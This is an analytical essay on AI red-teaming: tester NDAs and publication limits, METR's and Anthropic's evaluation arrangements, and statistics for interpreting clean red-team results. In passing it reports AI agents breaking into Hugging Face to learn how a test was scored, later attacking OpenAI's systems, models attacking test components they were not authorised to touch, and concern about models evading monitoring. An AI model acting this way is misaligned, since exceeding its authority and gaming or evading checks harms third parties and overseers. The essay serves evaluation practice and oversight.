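A developer can publish its testers' success rates, hours and disagreements, but the testers usually need permission to do so. OpenAI requires the outside organisations that assess its unreleased models to sign NDAs. In November 2025, it published excerpts from these contracts, which show in unusual detail what the organisations agree to.

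### What the contracts cover

Confidential information includes anything the tester learns about OpenAI's business, products or technology through the work, as well as the tester's own results and the terms of the contract. A clause on research adds OpenAI's unreleased models and all their output. A tester who signed all these terms could not quote an unreleased model's answer, describe a flaw they had found in it or tell a journalist what the contract forbids.

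OpenAI's testers may use their results for non-commercial research and teaching, but they must submit the work to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing it. The published clauses give OpenAI no deadline for replying and don't limit its reasons for refusing. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Checking accuracy can catch mistakes, but it also gives the company a chance to dispute how a tester interprets a result.

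| What a tester wants to disclose | What the excerpts allow |
|---|---|
| An unreleased model's answers | Only with OpenAI's written permission |
| Research based on the tester's own results | Only after OpenAI reviews it and approves it in writing |
| Non-commercial research on the version of a model that the public can use | One clause lifts confidentiality |
| The terms of the contract | Confidential |
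| Facts that are public, that the tester already knew or that someone else lawfully supplied | Not confidential |
| Information that the tester received more than two years ago | One clause lifts confidentiality, except for trade secrets |
| Information that a law or court order requires | Allowed, but the tester must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings |

OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative. The tester is a "Supplier" in some and a "Researcher" in others, so the excerpts probably come from more than one agreement, and the exceptions in the table may not all apply to a particular tester.

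The exception for public models is also narrow, because it applies to each version of a model separately. When OpenAI releases a model to customers, the helpful-only version and the early prototypes remain unreleased, so a biologist who had used the helpful-only version would still need permission to publish. The two-year limit probably won't help customers much, because something a tester learned in November 2025 could stay confidential until November 2027, when few people are likely to be using the same model.

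Individual experts can face even longer restrictions. When OpenAI invited applications for its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it warned that projects might "remain confidential for an indefinite period". Members could still publish their other research, and OpenAI said it had published many red-teaming findings itself, in system cards and blog posts. But the developer then chooses which findings to publish and how to describe them.

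### Why developers want secrecy

Some findings are dangerous to publish. If a chemist gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, publishing the conversation would give everyone else the explanation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this kind of danger as one reason for not publishing everything about its safety work. The other reason is that details of training and computing power would help competitors. Testers with early access could also exploit what they learn or tip off a rival company.

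These are good reasons to withhold a working attack or a training method, but much weaker reasons to withhold the number of testers who objected to the release.

The best argument for NDAs is that developers tell testers more when the testers can't pass it on. In November 2025, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for writing software. It also estimated how long a task, in a human expert's working time, OpenAI's models might complete with a 50% success rate within six months, and set an upper limit of 20 hours. For this estimate, METR assumed that OpenAI might have had equally capable models in-house 60 days before release. OpenAI then gave METR confidential information that made it more confident in the upper limit. Readers got a better-informed estimate, but they have to trust METR about the information behind it.

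### Ten testers and two objections

Suppose the pharmacy chain's ten testers all sign a contract like OpenAI's. They find six flaws in the chatbot, and the chain fixes them. Two testers still have serious objections. One thinks the fixes only block the exact wording of the attacks. The other thinks the chatbot should not recommend doses for children until a pharmacist checks every answer. The chain launches anyway, and its system card reports that ten outside testers found six flaws and that the chain fixed them all before launch.

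The sentence is true, but most readers would probably take it to mean that the testers were satisfied. The chain could have printed the same sentence whether none of the ten testers had objected or all of them had, so it gives readers no evidence about whether the testers agreed with the launch.

The testers' silence isn't evidence either, because their contract forbids them to talk. If they were free to talk and none had complained after six months, readers could take some reassurance from that.

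The system card also omits the number of attacks and the hours the testers spent. Six flaws in 200 attacks would suggest a much weaker chatbot than six flaws in 20,000 equally skilled attacks. Readers also can't tell whether anyone attacked the chatbot again after the fixes, which is the subject of the first objection.

This can happen even if the chain is honest. Someone had to reduce hundreds of conversations to a paragraph, and the fixed flaws were the easiest part to describe. But the chain could have added that two of the ten testers advised against the launch, and summarised their reasons without revealing an attack. The two might be wrong, and the chain could explain why it thinks so, which would give readers both arguments.

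### How OpenAI removed Labenz from the GPT-4 team

Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 in 2022, took his objections to people outside the project, and OpenAI removed him from the red team. The only detailed accounts of this are his own, in his essay and, at greater length, on a December 2023 podcast from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice.

When Labenz raised his worries about later models, staff told him they had a plan but couldn't discuss it. He replied that he felt obliged to tell someone more senior. By his account, staff neither permitted nor forbade this.

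Labenz then consulted a few friends in AI safety research, telling them what GPT-4 could do although OpenAI had not announced the model. They advised him to speak to the board of the non-profit that governed OpenAI and put him in touch with a member. The member had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had not used it, and promised to look into his concerns.

Another red teamer, whom Labenz had also consulted, told OpenAI what Labenz was doing. Labenz believes this person feared that news of such a powerful model would speed up the race between AI companies. The staff who ran the project called him to a video meeting, told him they had heard he was talking to people outside OpenAI, and ended his participation. The board member then wrote that Labenz was reportedly guilty of "indiscretions" and that they would handle the matter internally.

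Neither account includes OpenAI's version of events. The closest is a message from OpenAI staff that Labenz paraphrases in the podcast. After ChatGPT's launch, he advised OpenAI to tell its red teamers more about its plans, and staff replied that they had learned a lot from the first round and would do some things differently.

OpenAI could reasonably object to Labenz telling friends about an unannounced product, and few companies would keep a tester who did that. His conversation with the board member was different, because the board oversaw OpenAI and needed to know how the testing was going. If his account is right, the board member cut him off after hearing about him from the team he had criticised. A tester with a serious objection needs to be able to raise it with someone who doesn't depend on the team being criticised for information.

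Labenz kept quiet about the dispute for roughly a year, partly because he worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI. The system card came out during that year, so its first readers could not have known that one of the most active testers had left in this way.

### What METR tells its readers

METR also works under an NDA with OpenAI, but it tells readers how the agreement could affect its conclusions. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max says that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had only an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material and leave the conclusions alone. METR says the review changed neither its conclusions nor its tone, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had the same terms and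 the same warning.

Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions from its GPT-5 report in an online comment. They covered details of a list of assurances METR had requested from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Knowing this helps readers judge whether the missing material could have changed the result, but most people who read the report will never see the comment.

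METR's account of its access can be as informative as its results. METR received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. These dates show how little time METR had, which readers could not have learned from the final score.

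The report also lists assurances that METR relied on but did not verify. One was that OpenAI had not trained the model in a way that directly pressured it to hide misaligned reasoning. If that was wrong, METR might have underestimated the model. Readers can take this into account because METR disclosed the assumption.

METR used a similar arrangement for a report on several companies. According to METR's summary, reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each received a private report and could then approve which non-public evidence METR used in the public one. This lets METR compare companies that would not show each other their evidence, but a company can still keep embarrassing evidence out.

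### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the three found in six days at OpenAI's premises and what they could not examine.

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. The limits excluded OpenAI's own investigation, the changes it planned and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's systems. The investigators also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, so they could not test how it would have behaved under different instructions.

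They had planned to spend only two days there, but after they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set of about 1,300 transcripts. Writing down what was missing got them better evidence, which is a good reason for any tester to do the same.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, but it agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. The report begins with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased other passages and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. Readers can therefore see where material is missing and roughly what kind it is.

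METR did not change the tone of its June evaluation after OpenAI reviewed it, but in August the investigators edited their report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They also acknowledged that they had not wanted to discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected how they drafted and redacted the report. They stand by their conclusions. Their admission makes the report easier to interpret, but it is also direct evidence that testers who depend on a company's goodwill write differently because of it.

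Even with these limits, the report included details missing from OpenAI's own account, published the same day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI left out the prompt it had given the agents and all of the real messages they had exchanged. METR and Redwood quoted many of the messages. They also concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, whereas news stories had described an attempt to steal the answers.

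According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has asked for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. They would be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. That access would have removed one of the main weaknesses of the August report.

### Evaluators inside the company

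In its June report, METR argued that testing a model before release can't show whether the model is merely getting better at evading its developer's monitoring. Outsiders need deep access to the developer's internal systems to check that. This is one argument for the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published that month, explains that embedded evaluators could watch models during training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, but acknowledges that no standards exist for what they should see or how they should report it. Both companies initially sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak, according to Reuters reporting in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR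 Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

The terms that Anthropic announced on 15 October gave METR much more freedom than OpenAI's 2025 contracts had given testers. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public |
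| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to level 2 |

Six METR employees have the third level, with office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic is worried that the architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work with other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The six also can't share their work with METR colleagues, including those working with Anthropic on other projects.

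Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. With the same rights, the two unhappy testers at the pharmacy chain could publish their objections. If the chain cut part of their explanation, they could tell readers that they thought the cut was unjustified.

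Most evaluators do not yet have these rights. SecureBio is at the first level, so it needs approval to publish its review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays for its evaluation work, is also at an early stage of its partnership. Anthropic told Reuters that its partners other than METR had more limited access and publication rights. Transluce pointed out that OpenAI's embedded assessments also fall short of employee-like access.

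A right to publish is also of little use to an evaluator who has no access to the model. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together previously. Anthropic had promised to embed evaluators that same month.

### Testers without a contract

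Someone who tests a model through an ordinary account signs no NDA and can publish without asking anyone. METR tests some models this way, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks its evaluations of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as having had no company involvement. DeepSeek could not block those findings, but METR also had no internal information like the assurances OpenAI gave it.

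Companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to get past safeguards, so an independent tester who finds a serious flaw may lose their account or face a lawsuit. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a *legal safe harbour*, companies would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow rules for reporting flaws. Under a *technical safe harbour*, companies would also not suspend those researchers' accounts.

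The obvious objection is that criminals could claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies could let independent bodies, such as universities, vet researchers, or could offer a fair appeal to anyone whose account they suspend. Independent vetting would exclude some capable amateurs, but a company would no longer choose the testers who might embarrass it.

A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) addressed what happens after someone finds a flaw. It called for standard reports, programmes that accept a wide range of flaws and a central body to pass reports to everyone affected. A central body makes sense because one attack often works on several companies' models. A tester who reports it only to OpenAI may leave Google's customers exposed, and an NDA could prevent the tester from warning Google.

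Bounties have since given more outsiders permission to attack models, but NDAs and exclusions like OpenAI's make that permission narrower than the general protection Longpre and colleagues proposed.

The European Union published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help developers comply with its AI law. For the most capable models, companies that sign the code agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. They also agree to give some outside evaluators free access after release and not to retaliate against them for their testing or for publishing what they find.

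The evaluators must respect private data, avoid endangering the public and follow the company's procedure for reporting flaws. Under that procedure, the company can't delay publication for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would make a serious risk worse. A company could interpret that exception broadly, because publishing almost any successful attack would help someone misuse the model. But it would have to justify the delay, whereas OpenAI's published contract terms let OpenAI withhold approval without giving a reason.

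## How much does it prove when a red team finds nothing?

Suppose the pharmacy chain repairs its chatbot and brings back its ten testers. This time they make 300 attacks, and all of them fail. The chain can use statistics to estimate how often an attack could still work, but only under assumptions that red teams rarely meet.

### The limit from 300 failures

Let p be the chance that an attack succeeds. If every attack has the same chance and none affects another, n attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would produce such a run of failures less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives solves this equation:

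(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is simple to work out:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 failed attacks, the limit is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. This means that if more than 1% of such attacks worked, a test like this would have found one at least 95% of the time. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero.

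Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failed attacks in a row. At the roughly $1.54 per attack that Anthropic paid its crowdworkers, they would cost about $46,000. Experts who charged $100 an hour and made ten attacks an hour would cost $300,000.

### Ten people with 30 attempts each

Attacks by the same person tend to succeed or fail together. A tester who knows nothing about children's drug doses will probably miss a flaw in that area on the thirtieth attempt as well as the first. So 300 attacks by a few people provide less information than 300 attacks by 300 people.

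Survey researchers correct for this kind of overlap with a *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of attempts per person, and r is the correlation between one person's attempts, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same result). If r is 0.3 and each person makes 30 attempts, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.3, or 9.7. The ten testers' 300 attempts then count as only about 31 independent ones (300 ÷ 9.7), and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 9%.

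| Testers | Attempts each | Total attempts | Equivalent independent attempts | Upper limit on success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 188 | 1.6% |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 81 | 3.6% |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 31 | 9.2% |
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 | 33 | 8.7% |

In the last row, the ten testers do ten times as much work, but the limit barely changes. With a correlation of 0.3, ten people's attempts can never count as more than about 33 independent ones, however long they work. The chain would learn much more by hiring 20 new testers for an afternoon than by keeping the same ten for a month.

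The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. At 0.1, the limit for ten testers making 30 attempts each would be about 4%. The chain can't estimate the correlation from its own test, because 300 identical results don't show how much testers differ. To estimate it, the chain would need to have the testers try a weaker chatbot that some of them could break. The correction is also only approximate when every attempt fails, so 9% is a rough figure.

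Testers differ in effort and success. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attacks by 1,674 people on Crucible, a practice site run by the security company Dreadnode, which employs the researchers. Half the users made 18 attempts or fewer, while one made 37,698, almost 18% of the total. About 41% of users solved no challenges. Reporting only the number of attacks would make the search look far broader than it was.

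### A flaw that few people can find

Finding some flaws takes knowledge that most testers lack. Suppose 5% of the people the chain might hire could find a particular flaw. A random team of 20 would have about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of including none of them, and the chain would then get a clean result even if everyone worked hard. The chain would need 59 testers to bring that chance below 5%.

The hardest challenge on Crucible suggests that 5% is a realistic figure. Of the 311 people who tried it, 14 (4.5%) succeeded. A team of 20 picked at random from the 311 would have had about a 39% chance of including none of the 14. Some of the others might have succeeded if they had kept going, so the share with enough ability was probably higher than 4.5%.

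A developer that chooses its testers well should beat these odds. But a team of only pharmacists could be less likely than a randomly chosen team to find a flaw that only a frightened parent would think to look for.

### An attacker chosen for skill

Neither the 9% nor the 36% applies to a determined attacker. The 9% is an upper limit on how often attacks by people like the testers would succeed, and the 36% is for a team drawn at random. Criminals who attack are not a random sample, because the most skilled and motivated ones try hardest. They can also study the target first, and one of them may need to succeed only once before sharing the method with others.

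Even if a red team finds nothing, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the whole team did could still be very likely to succeed. 300 failures can't rule out a 1% success rate per attempt, and at that rate someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. On Crucible, only about 2% of individual attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried, so someone could honestly report either number as the success rate.

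Some tests in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card account for attackers who keep trying. In one set, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help within a set number of attacks. Gray Swan similarly estimated the chance that at least one of 15 prompt injection attempts would succeed, which averaged 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are more useful than a success rate per attempt. However, Gray Swan's test used 1,810 attacks from contests held months before Astra's release, so it doesn't show how well Astra would resist someone inventing new ones.

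The card also shows how little a zero can prove. OpenAI gave models extremely hard cybersecurity challenges and checked whether they would attack parts of the test they had no permission to touch. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI warned that this "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary". Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two results are compatible because the zero applied only to the situation OpenAI tested.

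### Counting expert hours

Evaluators can measure how long a skilled person takes to find a serious flaw, rather than count failed attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse in both, but it took them 10 minutes on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one.

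This measure has three advantages. It reflects what a skilled attacker can do, which an average tester's success rate does not. It also makes a clean result more informative, since a team that finds nothing in 200 hours at least knows that any flaw would have taken it longer than that to find. And readers can convert hours into money. At the $100 an hour that OpenAI paid its GPT-4 experts, seven hours would cost $700, which a criminal group could easily afford if it could find someone with the skill.

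The 40-fold figure is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The experts broke the earlier system with a publicly known method, so the 10 minutes don't include the time someone else spent inventing it. They had to develop a new method for the later system, which accounts for part of the difference.

Each figure also describes only one successful search. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour, one seven-hour search is compatible with an average search time anywhere from about two hours to more than 270. Several experts working separately on the same system would give a much better estimate.

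The institute expects that a novice would need far longer. It also cautions that its test measured whether the model complied with harmful requests, not whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them. Biological misuse is also one of the best-defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, puts the time at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer that published only the five-hour figure would badly mislead readers about its safeguards.

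The UK government's announcement of the report called the change "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. A comparison of two systems on one subject can't establish the general trend that this wording suggests. The report describes progress as uneven and says that some recent systems are still vulnerable to basic, widely available attacks.

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, published in April 2026, the institute needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to a system that customers never used. It also does not show that safeguards had weakened since the seven-hour result, because the two tests covered different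 subjects and used different requests.

Expert hours can also suddenly stop being a good measure of how hard a flaw is to find. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated method of finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. With such a tool, a flaw that used to take an expert a day to find may take very little human time.

By December 2025, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. This record should affect how readers interpret another team's failure to find one. Suppose a reader starts out 95% sure that a new system has such a flaw, and a team that would miss it 36% of the time finds nothing. The reader should still be about 87% sure:

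(0.95 × 0.36) ÷ (0.95 × 0.36 + 0.05) ≈ 0.87

The 95% starting figure is only illustrative. But when skilled teams keep finding flaws, a clean result from a team of unknown skill is stronger evidence that the team lacked skill than that the model is safe.

### People and programs on the same targets

If programs attack better than people do, a developer could avoid many of these staffing problems by automating the search. Crucible provides some evidence, because its users could attack the same challenges by hand or with a program. Users solved a challenge 69.5% of the time when any of their work on it looked automated, and 47.6% of the time when they worked entirely by hand. Automation appeared in only 347 cases, about 5% of the total.

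The gap probably exaggerates the benefit of automation. Users chose whether to automate, and those who could write an attack program may already have been more skilled. The researchers' labels also partly reflected persistence. They first classified sessions of ten requests or fewer as manual and those of more than 1,000 as automated, so a person who gave up after five tries usually counted as a manual failure. More than half of the automated cases also included manual work.

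Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably labelled some manual sessions as automated. They also note that people have little reason to write a program for an easy challenge, so automated and manual attempts were spread unevenly across the challenges. Their results show that people who automated did well, but not how much automation would have helped the others.

Automated sessions also involved far more attempts, averaging about 470 compared with eight for manual sessions. When users succeeded, the median time was 11.6 minutes with automation and 1.5 minutes by hand, though users probably solved the easiest challenges by hand before they thought of automating.

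Coverage matters more than either rate to a developer who wants to find every flaw. Of the 30 challenges, two were solved only by users with some automation and one only by users working by hand. That would support using both methods, but the numbers are tiny. Only one or two people tried automation on the challenge that was solved only by hand.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a paper on defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, explains why it is difficult to compare human attackers with automated ones. Human contestants range from experts to beginners who send the same thing repeatedly, so an average over all of them understates how strong the best are. Programs often make orders of magnitude more attempts, which can lower their success rate per attempt even when they find more flaws in less time. The paper suggests that the number of flaws found and the time taken can matter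 more than the rate. A fair test would give both sides the same budget and count the different flaws each one found.

Comparisons between staff and outsiders have the same weakness. Anthropic's staff found a type of attack that its crowdworkers had missed, and the UK institute found a flaw in GPT-5.5 that led OpenAI to change its safeguards. But staff know how the company built the system, and the institute gets access that ordinary outsiders don't. The two groups didn't have equal time and information in either case, so these findings don't show which group is better.

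### Work that automation has taken over

Developers now use programs for much of the repetitive work that crowdworkers did in 2022. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran attacks from earlier testing and had models such as GPT-Red write new ones. Other automated attackers held whole conversations and adjusted their approach after each reply, which Anthropic had needed people to do in 2022.

Automated attackers can share blind spots with the model, especially if the developer also trained the model against them. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half the prompts in one set of tests from an attacker it had not used in training, but two automated attackers from the same company may still miss the same weaknesses.

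A new model can also look safer against attacks written to break older models than it would against attacks written to break it. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, OpenAI's fixed sets of attacks came from programs told to break earlier models, so those models were bound to do worse on them. If OpenAI built the cyber tests the same way, part of Astra's lead comes from how OpenAI collected the attacks.

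People still decide what counts as harmful and whether an alarming answer would work in practice. When SecureBio tested Astra, one answer was the first to receive full marks on both of a biology test's criteria, but SecureBio's experts doubted that the plan was efficient or reliable enough to be practical. Someone who saw only the score would have thought the model more dangerous than the experts did.

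*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should support human judgement instead of replacing it, partly because red teamers need chances to develop their skills. If programs do all the easy attacks, beginners will have fewer ways to become the experts that developers need for the hard ones. The paper also notes that red teaming has no standard definition of success, a problem that faster automated attacks don't solve.

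### Security theatre, or one input among several

In the title of a 2024 paper, Feffer and colleagues ask whether red teaming is a "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" It would be theater if a developer tested its model mainly to look responsible. Majumdar and colleagues share this concern. They point out that the field has no agreed scope, structure or assessment criteria, and argue that red teaming becomes a performance unless the developer tracks each finding, fixes the problem and checks that the fix has not created another.

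A developer that wants a clean result can hire a few inexperienced testers, give them an afternoon and set a strict rule for what counts as a successful attack. Without agreed criteria for red-teaming, readers can't easily distinguish this exercise from a serious search.

Developers can reply that they never rely on red teaming alone. OpenAI says that when its tests of Astra find no failures, it considers that result alongside broader evaluations and simulations of real use. In one simulation, which used more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's coding work, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also adds monitoring and other safeguards, so an attack that works on the model may not work on the finished product.

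Red teaming shouldn't be expected to prove that a model is safe. Majumdar and colleagues call it a small part of a larger set of tools. But several tests provide much more assurance than one only if they tend to miss different flaws. If two independent tests would each miss a flaw 36% of the time, both would miss it only 13% of the time. If both miss it for the same reason, such as having no testers who read Farsi, the chance that both miss it stays at 36%.

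The reply also doesn't justify a vague report, because a developer that combines several kinds of evidence needs to know how strong each kind is, and so do the report's readers.

### What a report must state

A developer could answer the main questions about a clean result in a page or less, without revealing a single attack:

- Testers: how many took part, what they knew, which languages they used and how many attempts each person made.
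- Selection: who chose them, from what pool, and whether they had tested earlier models.
- Hours: the total, and the share done by the busiest few.
- Pay: the rate or prize, and what testers had to do to earn it.
- Access: the tools and information they had, and which safeguards were on.
- Model version: what they attacked, and what changed before release.
- Judging rule: what counted as success, who decided, and how often the judges agreed.
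- Failures: the number of unsuccessful attempts, the subjects they covered and any attacks that came close.
- Publication limits: what testers could not say, and who approved the account.

Without knowing the number of attempts per person, readers can't tell whether 300 failures are closer to 300 independent attempts or to 31.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card shows how much these details matter. It reports that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak found in OpenAI's private red-teaming campaigns on cybersecurity. But it doesn't give the number of testers or their hours, and blocking known attacks doesn't show that the model would withstand a new search. The card's account of the UK institute's test is less flattering to OpenAI but much more useful to readers, because it reports that an attack succeeded, that it took six hours, and that the institute couldn't verify the final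 version.
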